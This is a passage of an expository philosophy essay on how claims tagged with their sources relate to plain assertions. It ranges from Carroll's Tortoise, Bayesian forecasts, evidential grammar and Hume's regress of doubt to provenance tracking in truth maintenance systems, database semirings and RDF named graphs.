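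Apart from these exceptions, Geach thinks ordinary language has no sign of assertion. He thinks readers of nonfiction usually take a sentence as an assertion if it isn't part of a longer one. He tentatively suggests that thoughts may work the same way. In Spinoza's example, a boy who thinks of a winged horse and knows nothing that rules it out can't help believing in it. This is close to Cosmides and Tooby's idea that the mind treats information as true just by letting it move freely. On either account, if Ana puts a tag around a claim, she stops asserting that claim and asserts the longer one.

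### The Tortoise's notebook

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles also tries to make up for something missing by writing more words. The Tortoise has him enter two premises and a conclusion, based on Euclid, in his notebook:

- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

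The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant another premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise grants it as soon as Achilles has written it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says the Tortoise must accept Z, because it follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, so Achilles writes it down as D. Then he needs E, which says that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise thinks they have reached step 1,001 and expects several million more.

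Nobody replied to Carroll in his lifetime, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic. The usual lesson is that inferring something is different from accepting another premise. A and B already imply Z, but the Tortoise has failed to draw that conclusion, and Achilles can't draw it for him by writing down more premises.

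Gilbert Ryle drew a stronger lesson. He argued that "if p, then q" is a licence to infer q from p, not a premise, because treating it as a premise would start Carroll's regress. Geach disagrees. "It will rain, therefore the match is off" is not logically valid, and he says no licence could make it so. With the premise "if it will rain, the match is off" added, the argument is valid and needs no further premise, so the regress never begins. Geach is right about what makes the argument valid, but the Tortoise can still admit its validity without drawing the conclusion.

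Ana would be in the same position as Achilles if she tried to reach a conclusion about the weather by adding tags. "The newspaper says that it will rain" does not give her "It will rain", and neither does "Ben says that the newspaper says that it will rain." As in Carroll's notebook, the lines get longer and the conclusion never arrives. She is worse off than Achilles, though, because his first two premises already implied his conclusion and hers doesn't. She also needs a premise that connects the newspaper with the weather:

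1. The newspaper says that it will rain.
2. If the newspaper says that it will rain, it will rain.
3. So it will rain.

The argument is now valid, and she only has to draw the conclusion. But suppose she wants a tag on the second line too, and changes it to "The editor says that if the newspaper says that it will rain, it will rain." The conclusion no longer follows, because the editor may be wrong.

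More tagged lines will not help. Imagine a world in which every source says exactly what Ana has recorded and all of them are wrong about tomorrow. Every line in her notebook is true in that world, and it stays dry. So no collection of lines of the form "s says that q" implies that it will rain, however many sources there are and however well they agree. (The tags must use "says" and not a verb like "points out".)

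### One forecast with numbers

Ana could reply that she never needs to conclude that it will rain. She only needs to know how likely it is, and that depends on how good the newspaper is. Suppose that when it is going to rain, the newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.9, and when it is going to be dry, it forecasts rain with probability 0.3. Before she looks, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. She then reads a forecast of rain, and works out the probability by Bayes' theorem:

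P(rain | forecast) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

In a hundred such days, fifty would be wet and fifty dry. The newspaper would forecast rain on forty-five of the wet days and fifteen of the dry ones, so forty-five of its sixty rain forecasts would be right.

Ana has not concluded that it will rain. She has, however, concluded that rain has a probability of 0.75, and this is a claim about the weather with no source tag. To get it, she used four other claims without tags:

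- The newspaper forecast rain.
- It does so with probability 0.9 when rain is coming.
- It does so with probability 0.3 when rain is not coming.
- Rain had a probability of 0.5 before she read the forecast.

She may know where she got each of these, but the calculation uses the claims themselves and not the fact that somebody made them. Suppose she knows the two rates only because a consumer magazine published them. "The magazine says that the rates are 0.9 and 0.3" doesn't tell her what to put into the formula until she decides how far to trust the magazine. Say she thinks there is an 80% chance that its figures are right. If they are wrong, she assumes that the newspaper forecasts rain 60% of the time whatever the weather is going to be. Then, provided the magazine's accuracy has nothing to do with tomorrow's weather:

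P(forecast | rain) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

P(forecast | dry) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

P(rain | forecast) = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.36) = 0.70

The two rates are no longer on her list of untagged claims, but three new items are: that the magazine published those figures, that they have an 80% chance of being right, and that the newspaper would otherwise forecast rain 60% of the time. She could attribute the 80% to a friend who knows about magazines, and then she would need a figure for the friend. (She may also have misread the forecast, which would need another probability.)

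She can't begin the calculation without her own numerical estimate of the magazine's reliability. A newspaper's forecast of rain would make rain certain if the paper forecast rain only before wet days, and would rule rain out if it did so only before dry days. The fact that a magazine printed two numbers is compatible with its being like either newspaper.

Ana might instead attribute the whole result: "By the magazine's figures, and starting from even chances, the probability of rain is 0.75." The arithmetic is correct, but it would be just as correct if the magazine had made its figures up. She is then like a reader whom Achilles describes, who accepts that if A and B are true then Z must be, but doesn't accept A and B. Ana still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and this result doesn't help her until she has some view of how good the magazine's figures are.

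Ana need not have thought about any of these numbers. Most people who take an umbrella after reading a forecast rely on the newspaper out of habit and have never estimated how often it is right. This is a good objection to the view that the untagged items must all be beliefs. It also suggests a point Ryle could have made about licences, that a habit doesn't have to make an inference valid as long as it leads to the right conclusion often enough. But a habit has no source tag either, and Ana may find it harder to question than a number she has written down.

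So something untagged must connect the report with the weather. It can be a probability or a habit, and it need not be certain. It also need not be any particular item on Ana's list, since she can attribute any one of them while relying on other items.

### “I believe that p”

Ana seems to need no such assessment when the source is herself. If she writes "Ana believes that it will rain", she attributes the claim to herself, and she might think she loses nothing by doing so. She could treat herself as one more informant whose reports she stores.

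G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say something like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." If Ana says this, it could easily be true, since it often rains without her knowing. Ben can say "It is raining, but Ana doesn't believe that it is" without any oddity. Ana can say it about her own past, and she can also suppose it: "If it is raining and I don't believe it, I'll get wet." It becomes absurd only when she asserts it about herself now. This is what we would expect from Geach's test, because the content is consistent and the trouble comes from asserting it. In asserting the first half, Ana presents herself as believing that it is raining, and then she denies that she believes it.

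Moore's paradox shows that "It is raining" and "I believe that it is raining" are different claims, since one can be true while the other is false. Yet Ana cannot treat them as independent the way she treats the weather and the newspaper. Gareth Evans explained why in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks Ana whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about armies, alliances and politicians, just as she would if asked whether there will be a war. She doesn't look inside herself for a belief. Normally, then, she answers "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true.

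So Ana can't work out the plain claim from the attributed one. To find out whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the forecast and the clouds. By the time she can write "Ana believes that it will rain", she has already made up her mind about the rain.

She would also be wrong to count her own belief as further evidence. The forecast raised the odds of rain from even to three to one, a probability of 0.75. If she then notes that she expects rain, treats the note as a second report as reliable as the newspaper's, and multiplies the odds by three again, she gets nine to one, a probability of 0.9, although she has learned nothing new about the weather.

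Evans's procedure doesn't cover every case. A person can discover from her own behaviour that she believes something. Someone who sincerely says that lifts are safe, but always finds a reason to take the stairs, might conclude that part of her believes they are dangerous. She can then say without absurdity, "Apparently I believe that lifts are dangerous, but they aren't." Critics have also pointed out that when Ana considers whether there will be a war, she may form a new opinion instead of discovering one she already had. Old beliefs are another exception. If Ana finds last year's notebook, she can treat its author as an informant, as Neurath thought Crusoe should.

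Neurath wanted to treat present beliefs in the same way. This may be the best policy for a shared archive, but only Ana has to make up her mind about the weather to write her entry truthfully. If she had forgotten that she was Ana, she could write "It will rain, but Ana doesn't believe it" without finding it strange.

### Languages that mark the source

Some languages have source tags built into their grammar, which linguists call evidentials. Alexandra Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, bases her account of them on a study of about 700 languages. In some languages with evidentials, a speaker always has to show whether she saw something, heard it, inferred it or got it from someone else. Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru, has three main markers. *A reanalysis of Quechuan evidentials* illustrates them with the word for "it is raining". The ending *=mi* shows that the speaker sees the rain,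 *=si* that someone told her, and *=chá* that she is conjecturing. AnderBois explains that if a speaker leaves the marker out, hearers take her to have direct evidence.

A speaker who uses *=mi* normally commits herself to the claim that it is raining and adds how she knows. In this respect, the marker is closer to Geach's "has pointed out" than to "the newspaper says that", which doesn't commit her to the claim it reports. Speakers can therefore mark the source of everything they say and still make direct claims about the world.

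A speaker who uses *=si*, by contrast, need not be committed to what she reports, and so doesn't assert it, according to Martina Faller. AnderBois gives an example in which a Quechua speaker reports something and then denies it, and linguists have found similar examples in various other languages. Yet Faller points out that speakers often use *=si* to answer the question under discussion. She finds this puzzling because the speaker seems to offer the claim as the answer without vouching for it.

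One of Aikhenvald's examples, from the Amazonian language Nheêngatú, shows how natural it is to move from a report to the claim it reports. You see Aldevan leave to go fishing, and when his aunt Marcilha asks where he is, you tell her without adding a marker of your source. When a friend later asks Marcilha the same thing, she says that he went fishing and adds *paá*, which shows that someone told her. The friend wanted to know where Aldevan was, not what people were saying about him. If the friend walks down to the river to look for Aldevan, he has moved from the report to the claim himself.

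Linguists disagree about how to explain this. In earlier work Faller held that the speaker of a *=si* sentence "presents" the reported claim without asserting it. AnderBois instead gives this marker the same kind of meaning as the others, and explains the denials by a shift to someone else's perspective. Either way, speakers can pass on a claim without committing themselves to it, so the hearer still has to decide whether to believe it.

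Aikhenvald reports that a clause can contain two evidentials, one of which elaborates the source of the other. Aikhenvald (2023) notes in *Speaking about knowledge* that Mamaindê, a language of southern Amazonia, has different markers for secondhand and thirdhand reports. In Jarawara, another Amazonian language, a man described coming upon another group's old camp. He marked the verb to show that he and his companions saw the place, and the noun to show that they knew only from others that it had been a camp. In a few languages, people can question or negate an evidential, so even these markers aren't signs of assertion in Frege's sense.

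A marker can also accompany the sort of claim that Schlick and Pryor thought needed no support. Tariana has five evidentials, and a speaker who says that she feels sick uses the one for things she perceives without seeing them. Speakers explain, "I cannot see what I feel." If she says that a man who is vomiting feels sick, she uses the visual one. But the markers don't always record exactly where a claim came from. One Tariana speaker looked at his bank account, saw that a payment had arrived, and told Aikhenvald so using the marker for inference. Another speaker said he chose it because Aikhenvald had not seen the account.

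The speaker puts forward the outermost marker in a sentence as correct and gives no source for it, however many markers the sentence contains. Marcilha's *paá* indicates that somebody told her about the fishing, but not how she knows this. Aikhenvald observes that evidentials have no direct connection with truth, and that people can lie by choosing the wrong one. If Marcilha had made the story up, her *paá* would be a lie even if Aldevan happened to be out fishing.

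## Whether doubts about sources add up to total doubt

When Ana allowed for the chance that the magazine had its figures wrong, her probability of rain fell from 0.75 to 0.70. She could also doubt her opinion of the magazine, and then doubt how well she had weighed that doubt. If each step lowers the probability a little, a person who kept checking her sources, herself included, might end up believing nothing.

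### Hume's endless corrections

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that reason demands exactly this. He starts with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them, so someone who has added up a long column of figures should ask how often her sums have been wrong before. Her confidence in the total is then only a probability, and it depends on her record. Hume extends this to every kind of judgement:

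1. Ana judges from the evidence that it will probably rain.
2. She has sometimes judged badly, so she should correct this judgement by an estimate of how reliable she is.
3. She may have got that estimate wrong, so she should correct for that as well.
4. The third judgement is as fallible as the others and needs a fourth, and so on without end.

Hume says that each correction must weaken the original belief, even if it favours the judgement before it, because the correction is itself only probable. He concludes that nothing is left of the belief in the end, however strong it was at first, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum."

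Hume didn't expect anyone to end up in this state. He thought nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe. After the first or second correction the mind strains, and its thoughts become too faint to affect its beliefs. He uses the argument to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, since reasoning alone would have destroyed it. So on his account Ana goes on expecting rain because she can't keep up her doubts, not because they are mistaken.

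According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Thomas Reid later criticized the argument harshly, though he agreed that reason cannot defend reason, and David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

Hume gives no numbers, but he seems to have multiplication in mind. Suppose each judgement in the series has a 99% chance of being correct. Multiplying the chances for n judgements gives 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for a hundred judgements, less than 0.0001 for a thousand, and approaches zero as n grows.

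Even if multiplying were the right thing to do, the result wouldn't have to be zero, because the doubts might shrink quickly enough. For example,

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

Quine made the general point in his 1946 lectures on Hume, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg note in *Fading Foundations* (2017). They think Quine's point leaves out the real mistake, which is multiplying the probabilities at all. If errors at different steps are independent, 0.99ⁿ is the probability that *every* judgement in the series is correct. But it can rain even if Ana was wrong about how good a judge she is, so 0.99ⁿ isn't the probability of rain. If Ana applied the same corrections to "It will be dry", the probability of that would fall to zero too. But it will either rain or be dry, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

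Hume's own examples also count against the idea that a correction always weakens a belief. He says a mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. He adds that merchants lay out their accounts in a way that makes the totals more trustworthy than the accountant's skill alone would.

### The missing term

David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg correct the calculation by allowing for claims that are true although their support is false. Number the original claim 0, the claim that supports it 1, the claim that supports that one 2, and so on. Let P(n) be the probability of claim n. Then

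P(n) = a·P(n+1) + b·(1 − P(n+1))

By the rule of total probability, the probability of a claim is a × P(its support is true) + b × P(its support is false), where a is the probability of the claim if its support is true and b is its probability if its support is false. Hume's multiplication keeps only the first term.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate the formula with a bacterium named Barbara. Bacteria have only one parent. Suppose a daughter has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if her mother has it, and with probability 0.04 if her mother lacks it. Claim 0 is that Barbara has the trait, claim 1 is that her mother has it, and so on back through a line of mothers with no beginning. Every claim in the line is uncertain, and yet the calculation has a definite answer:

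P(0) = b / (1 − a + b) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

The answer is 0.8 because at that proportion the gains and losses of the trait balance. Suppose a generation has 1,000 bacteria, 800 with the trait and 200 without, and each has one daughter. About 1% of the 800, or eight bacteria, have a daughter without the trait, and about 4% of the 200, also eight, have a daughter with it. The next generation is therefore again 800 and 200. If the proportion starts anywhere else, it moves towards 0.8.

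For a chain of n steps that does have a far end, the formula is

P(0) = 0.8 + 0.95ⁿ × (P(n) − 0.8)

The 0.95 is a − b, which measures how much a claim's probability depends on its support. Over n steps, the influence of the far end of the chain shrinks to 0.95ⁿ, or about 0.60 after ten steps and 0.006 after a hundred. The table gives the probability that Barbara has the trait when someone is certain about her earliest ancestor.

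| Steps back to the ancestor | Ancestor certainly had the trait | Ancestor certainly lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.321 |
| 50 | 0.815 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". It gives people a better reason to stop tracing a chain than tiredness, the one Klein mentions. At these rates, whatever lies more than ninety steps back can change the answer by less than one percentage point, so Ana can stop there even if she knows nothing about the earlier steps.

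There are exceptions. If b is 0, a claim is never true without its support, so the second term vanishes, leaving Hume's product. If a is also 1, each claim is true exactly when the next one is, so all of them have the same probability, but an endless chain doesn't determine that probability. The rates can also vary from step to step. If a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 fast enough along the chain, some of the far end's influence remains. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, half of it remains however long the chain becomes.

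Hume's doubts concern judgements about judgements. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also prove that an endless series of probability statements about probability statements has the same mathematical form as the example of mothers and daughters, so the effect of Hume's doubts on Ana's belief depends on b. Suppose that when she judges badly, she is right half the time, as she would be by guessing, so that b = 0.5. With a = 0.99, the endless series leaves her belief with a probability of 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. For that probability to fall to 0.5, which would be a fair reading of Hume's "a total suspense of judgment", b would have to be 0.01. Her bad judgements would then be wrong 99 times in 100, far more often than if she guessed.

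The correction is less reassuring for rumours. Suppose a hundred people pass on, one to the next, whether a bridge is closed. Someone who hears "closed" says "closed" with probability 0.99, and someone who hears "open" says "closed" with probability 0.04. If each person relies only on the one before, the last will tell Ana "closed" with probability 0.801 if the bridge is closed and 0.795 if it is open. If she thought the two were equally likely before she heard "closed", she should now put the probability that the bridge is closed at 50.2%. After a long chain, she has about a 0.8 probability of hearing "closed" whether the bridge is closed or open. So endless doubts about the messengers return her belief to where it was before anyone spoke to her, rather than driving it to zero. It is therefore useful for a source tag to record how many people a message has passed through.

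### Lewis and Reichenbach

Hume's calculation reappeared in a dispute that ran from 1930 to 1952. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held that "It will probably rain" is short for something like "It will probably rain, given those clouds." If the presence of clouds is only probable too, that claim needs a condition of its own. Lewis thought the series had to end in something certain, and wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

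Like Lewis, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach treats a probability statement with no condition as an abbreviation of one that has a condition, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*. But he saw no reason why the conditions should end in a certainty. He described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space", and thought Lewis's demand for one was left over from the rationalist idea that only certainty is real knowledge. Lewis answered that unless some probabilities hold without support from others, none of them hold.

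Lewis's main argument relied on the faulty multiplication. He said that the probability of a claim is its probability given its support, times the probability of the support, so the product would go to zero unless something was certain. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake independently in 1948, but conceded within a month when Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter the next March. Reichenbach confronted Lewis with the missing term at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in December 1951. Lewis replied that he doubted it would help, and that Reichenbach would have to prove that such a series could settle on a value other than zero. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without having published a proof, but the example of Barbara's ancestors provides one.

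The example refutes Lewis's argument, but it doesn't show that anybody's beliefs have this structure. No bacterium has infinitely many ancestors. Reichenbach needed only the weaker claim that a chain can stop at something uncertain and still yield a useful probability.

### When the report itself is uncertain

Richard Jeffrey, a later American philosopher, developed that claim. He held that probability can go all the way down, so that a person may learn from experience without becoming certain of anything. Bayes' theorem, as Ana used it on the newspaper's forecast, treats the report as a fact once she has read it. Jeffrey's rule lets her be unsure what the report was:

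new P(p) = P(p | report) × P(report) + P(p | no report) × P(no report)

With the newspaper's rates, a forecast of rain gives rain a probability of 0.75. If the newspaper doesn't forecast rain, the probability is 0.125. Suppose Ana only glimpses the front page from across a café and is 80% sure that it forecasts rain. Then

P(rain) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.600 + 0.025 = 0.625

The first two figures must stay the same when she glimpses the page. If she also notices that the man reading the newspaper has a wet umbrella, she has learned something about the weather that didn't come through the forecast, and the rule no longer applies in this form.

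Lewis would have looked for a certainty to support the 80%, such as a description of exactly how the page looked to Ana. Jeffrey answers that there may be no such description. Ana can be 80% sure of what she saw without being able to state any evidence for it, just as people can recognize a face without being able to list its features. In that case, her record contains no certain sentence that supports the 80%.

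The rule also shows how a doubt about a doubt can be harmless. Suppose Ana isn't sure that 80% is right, and thinks that 70% and 90% are equally reasonable. The probability of rain is 0.5625 with 70% and 0.6875 with 90%. The average is 0.625, the same as with 80%, so the extra doubt doesn't change her probability. It would lower it only if she had more reason to think that 80% was too high than too low.

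But Ana uses the 80% figure without a source tag. The rule covers what to do with the figure once she has it, but not where to get it or whether to believe somebody who says "80%" after a glance in a café.

### Where the two rates come from

The same is true of the endless chain. Its far end is irrelevant, but every step uses both rates, a and b. If Ana gets them from a laboratory, she has to decide how far to trust the laboratory before she can use them, as she did with the magazine.

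*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* raises a version of this objection. In the version of the bacterium example it discusses, b is 0.02 and the answer is 2/3. Anyone who accepts the general premise that the two rates hold in every generation can deduce that answer in a few lines, but their belief then rests on that premise and not on the infinitely many claims about ancestors. If someone instead tries to support the claim about Barbara by the claim about Barbara's mother, that claim by the one about her grandmother, and so on, every step brings in another claim that needs support. Deducing 2/3 from the general premise doesn't show that reasoning in this second way would justify anything. The paper grants that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify an unconditional one, but adds that foundationalists can accept this too, because those conditional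 probabilities may rest on basic beliefs. Roche, in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, likewise argues that the mathematical result is compatible with foundationalism.

In their book, Atkinson and Peijnenburg consider the complaint that they have merely exchanged one basic belief for infinitely many conditional probabilities. They reply that the two differ in kind, because a basic belief is that something is the case, or is likely to be, while a conditional probability is only about what to expect if something else is the case. They add that people can question the conditional probabilities too, and support them by further chains. They also consider how their example about bacteria differs from a fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs. They answer that the probabilities for bacteria come from observation and experiment, whereas nothing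 outside the tale supports the magical ones. They don't object to a foundationalism that gives conditional probabilities this role.

This reply succeeds against Lewis because nothing in it has to be certain. It also shows that any particular rate can be questioned, although a further chain supporting *a* would need its own rates.

The contrast between "if" claims and plain ones is also less sharp when somebody measures a rate. To find a, a biologist takes a batch of mothers that have the trait and counts how many of their daughters have it too. If 990 out of 1,000 do, she writes down 0.99. To do the count, she has to decide whether each daughter has the trait, and each decision is a plain claim about a bacterium. She can label each claim with her name and the time, as Neurath would have wanted, but she has to accept the claims themselves to get the 990.

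## How databases and reasoning programs end the chain

The biologist can decide as she goes along which of her labelled claims to accept. The designer of a computer program has to decide in advance what the program will do when it reaches a claim with no recorded source. Since the 1970s, designers have built several systems that store the origin of every belief or row of data, and each system ends the chain of sources differently.

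One example is enough to compare them. Suppose Ana has a program that plans her journeys, and it stores four claims:

- **a.** The river is above two metres.
- **b.** The council closes the bridge whenever the river is above two metres.
- **c.** The council's website says that the bridge is closed.
- **q.** The bridge is closed.

The program derives q from a and b. It also has a rule that lets it believe the website about closures, so it can derive q from c alone. Then Ana finds that she misread the website, which lists a different bridge, and she withdraws c. The program should still believe q, because a and b imply it.

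### Premises with nothing behind them

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) records the inferences drawn by a reasoning program and works out which beliefs currently stand. McCarthy wanted to replace this separate database of reasons with outer sentences.

Each belief has a "node", and each node has one or more "justifications", which record the ways of deriving the belief. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the simplest kind of justification as two lists of other nodes. A justification of this kind is valid if the program believes everything on the first list (the "inlist") and nothing on the second (the "outlist"). A node with a valid justification is "in", and any other node is "out". If q is out, the program has no grounds for thinking that the bridge is closed, but it does not necessarily have grounds for thinking that it is open.

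A premise is a node with a justification whose lists are both empty. Such a justification is always valid because it sets no conditions, and the chain ends there. In Ana's program, a, b and c are premises, and q has two justifications, (a, b) and (c). The system picks one valid justification as q's current support. Say it picks (c). When Ana withdraws c, the following happens:

1. The system removes c's empty justification, and c goes out.
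2. The justification (c) is no longer valid, so the system suspends q and everything that rested on q, such as the advice to take the long way to work.
3. It looks at q's other justification. Both a and b are in, and neither depends on q, so q comes back in and brings the advice with it.

If the river gauge turns out to be broken too, a goes out, and q goes out with it. The people who still thought highly of their own judgement after learning that their test scores were fake had no such list of which beliefs depended on the scores.

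Doyle also had to deal with loops. If the program has noticed that drivers take the long way round when the bridge is closed, and infers in both directions, it has a justification for "Drivers are taking the long way" that cites q, and a justification for q that cites the drivers. Once a and c are gone, the system can mark both remaining claims in, so that each has a valid justification, or mark both out, so that neither does. The rule for valid justifications allows either marking. Doyle therefore also required support to be "well-founded", which means that the system can trace it back to an end point without going round in a circle. Under this requirement, both claims go out. If Ana had seen the drivers for herself, the claim about them would have its own empty justification, and q would come back in.

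The chain can also end at the outlist. The program might believe the website unless it has reason to think that the site is out of date. The justification for q then has c on its inlist and "The website is out of date" on its outlist. It depends partly on the program not believing the outlist claim, and a claim that nobody believes needs no source. This is close to Huemer and Pryor's view that Ana may believe her eyes when the leaf looks green, without having any belief about the lamp.

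Doyle calls a belief held in this way an assumption. If q rests on c alone and Ana then sees cars crossing the bridge, the system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, picks one, and adds a justification for a belief on that assumption's outlist. In this case, "the website is out of date" comes in, so q goes out.

### Assumptions labelled with themselves

Johan de Kleer found Doyle's system frustrating because it could consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare what follows if the website is right with what follows if it is wrong, the program had to keep switching between them. De Kleer's version stores a "label" with every belief, listing the sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. If a, b and c are assumptions, then q has the label

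{{a, b}, {c}}

This means that q follows if the program assumes both a and b, or if it assumes c. It also follows from a and c together, but the label omits that set because c alone is enough. To find out whether q still holds without c, the program doesn't have to suspend anything. It checks whether its remaining assumptions include one of the sets in the label. They include {a, b}, so q holds.

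The entries at the end of the chain are short. De Kleer writes each entry as a claim, its label and its justifications:

- Premise: (p, {{ }}, {( )})
- Assumption: (A, {{A}}, {(A)})

The premise has a label containing one empty set, because p holds whatever the program assumes. (A label with no sets in it belongs to a claim that doesn't follow from any consistent assumptions.) De Kleer treats a label as an implication, so the label of q means "if a and b, or if c, then q". The assumption A is labelled with itself and justified by itself, which looks like the kind of circle that Doyle ruled out, but its label means only "if A, then A". Aristotle complained that a circular proof establishes nothing more than this. De Kleer's system records only such implications, and it can store all these labels without determining whether the bridge is closed.

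De Kleer also distinguishes what someone assumes from the decision to assume it, and uses "assumption" for the decision. He calls assumptions "the foundation to which every datum's support can be ultimately traced" and thinks it makes little sense to derive a foundation from something else. He reports that this view provoked "considerable controversy", so he allowed programs to give justifications for assumptions after all. A decision isn't true or false, but Ana can still ask who made it and why, and some of de Kleer's readers evidently wanted programs to record the answer.

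One use he describes is finding faults in electronic circuits. A program assumes that each component works, predicts the voltages and compares them with measurements. If a prediction that relies on components 1 and 2 both working contradicts a measurement, the program records that those two assumptions cannot both be right, and discards only the conclusions that need both.

The program could handle two newspapers that disagree about the bridge in the same way. A newspaper that contradicts itself is harder to handle. If the program has a single assumption that the newspaper is right, a contradiction removes everything that rests on that assumption, so the program would need a separate assumption for each article.

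Keeping these records adds work, as Harman's point about clutter would suggest, but it can save more work than it adds. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, in which every value has to go through a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which keeps earlier choices while it varies later ones, takes 14, and a program can avoid eight of those by recording what each result depended on. But n assumptions can be combined in up to 2ⁿ ways, more than a billion for thirty assumptions, so de Kleer attaches assumptions to beliefs instead of listing the beliefs that hold under each combination.

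### Provenance as algebra

Databases face a similar problem when they combine rows from different tables to answer a query. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, tag each stored row with its own name and calculate a tag for every result. They multiply the tags of rows that a derivation uses together and add the tags of alternative derivations. If a, b and c are rows in Ana's database, q gets the tag

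q = ab + c

They use 0 for a row that isn't in the table and 1 for one that is. When Ana withdraws c, she sets it to 0, and the tag becomes ab + 0 = ab. If she withdraws a as well, the tag becomes 0, and q is gone.

Ana can use the same tag to answer other questions by substituting other things for the letters. If the tables contain two copies of a, five of b and one of c, then there are 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 ways to derive q. To find out whether q holds, she replaces each letter with true or false, multiplication with "and", and addition with "or". For probabilities, the letters must stand for events. Suppose the three rows are correct independently of one another, with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The probability that at least one derivation works is then 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.37. Putting the probabilities directly into ab + c gives 0.4, which is too high because it counts twice the case in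 which both derivations work.

A structure with this kind of addition and multiplication is called a commutative semiring. It obeys most of the familiar laws of arithmetic but needn't allow subtraction. Green and colleagues show that for queries that only combine, select and merge rows, substituting values before running the query gives the same result as substituting them afterwards. Ana can therefore calculate ab + c today and decide next week how far to trust each row, but until she does, she can't tell from the tag whether the bridge is closed.

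It does tell her more than a list of sources would. In one of their examples, two results both draw on rows r and s:

first result = 2s² + rs

second result = 2r² + rs

The first result has three derivations. Two use s twice, and the third uses r and s. If r proves unreliable and Ana sets it to 0, the first result remains, with the tag 2s², and the second disappears. A note saying "came from r and s" would be accurate for both results, so she couldn't tell from it which one to give up.

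### An endless series with a short answer

Some database rules refer to their own results. Suppose the council's website reposts any notice that is already on it. Let p be the notice about the bridge, x the clerk's original entry, and y the row that sets up the reposting. The notice can come from the clerk, or from the reposting of the notice itself:

p = x + y·p

Replacing p on the right-hand side by x + y·p gives x + yx + yyp. Doing it again and again gives

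p = x + yx + yyx + yyyx + …

The clerk posted the notice, or the clerk posted it and the website reposted it once, or twice, and so on. If Ana asks how many derivations there are, the correct answer is infinity.

The equation alone doesn't always determine whether p holds. If the clerk never made an entry, x is 0 and the equation becomes p = y·p. With reposting switched on, both "p is true" and "p is false" satisfy this, just as both markings did in the case of the drivers. Green and colleagues take the smallest solution, which a program can approach by starting with p = 0 and applying the rule repeatedly. If x is 0, p stays at 0, so reposting alone can't make p true.

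If x is not 0 and Ana only wants to know which rows p depends on, she can use a law of absorption:

x + yx = x

Any set of correct rows that makes the second derivation work also makes the first work, so the second adds nothing. Every later term in the series also contains x, so they all disappear, leaving p = x. De Kleer applied the same law when he left {a, c} out of q's label, since c + ac = c. In semirings with this law and finitely many elements, a program can calculate the answer without writing out the series. It counts a new derivation of a result only if it needs less than those already found, and stops when it finds no more such derivations.

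A calculation can also give a finite answer without absorption. The one for Barbara the bacterium can be written as p = 0.04 + 0.95p, which has the same form as the rule for the notice. Its series, 0.04 + 0.038 + 0.0361 + …, adds up to the same 0.8 as before. No term can be dropped, but the terms shrink fast enough for the total to be finite.

### Graphs that assert themselves

The systems described so far belong to a single program. On the web, anyone can publish data, so a reader has to know who vouches for it. The semantic web is a project for publishing data in a form that programs can combine. Its basic format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), in which each statement is a "triple" of subject, predicate and object, such as "the bridge – has status – closed". A set of triples is called a graph.

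RDF gave publishers no way to indicate whether they were asserting a graph or only passing it on. *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust* (Carroll, Bizer and colleagues, 2005) proposed giving each graph a name, so that other graphs, or the graph itself, could refer to it. It also added the properties "assertedBy" and "quotedBy". A newspaper might assert an article, while a service that distributes the article would only quote it.

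Each of these properties connects a graph to a "warrant", the record of a commitment by some person or organization, which they call an authority. But a warrant is more data, and a reader can ask who asserted that. To stop the series, they let a graph be its own warrant. In plain words, such a graph might contain:

- The bridge is closed.
- This graph is the warrant for asserting this graph.
- The authority for this graph is the council.

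If the council authorized the graph, for example by publishing it on its own site or digitally signing it, the graph has the force of "We assert this". Carroll and colleagues compare this to making a promise by saying that you make it, as in the words "I promise to pay the bearer" on the British twenty-pound note.

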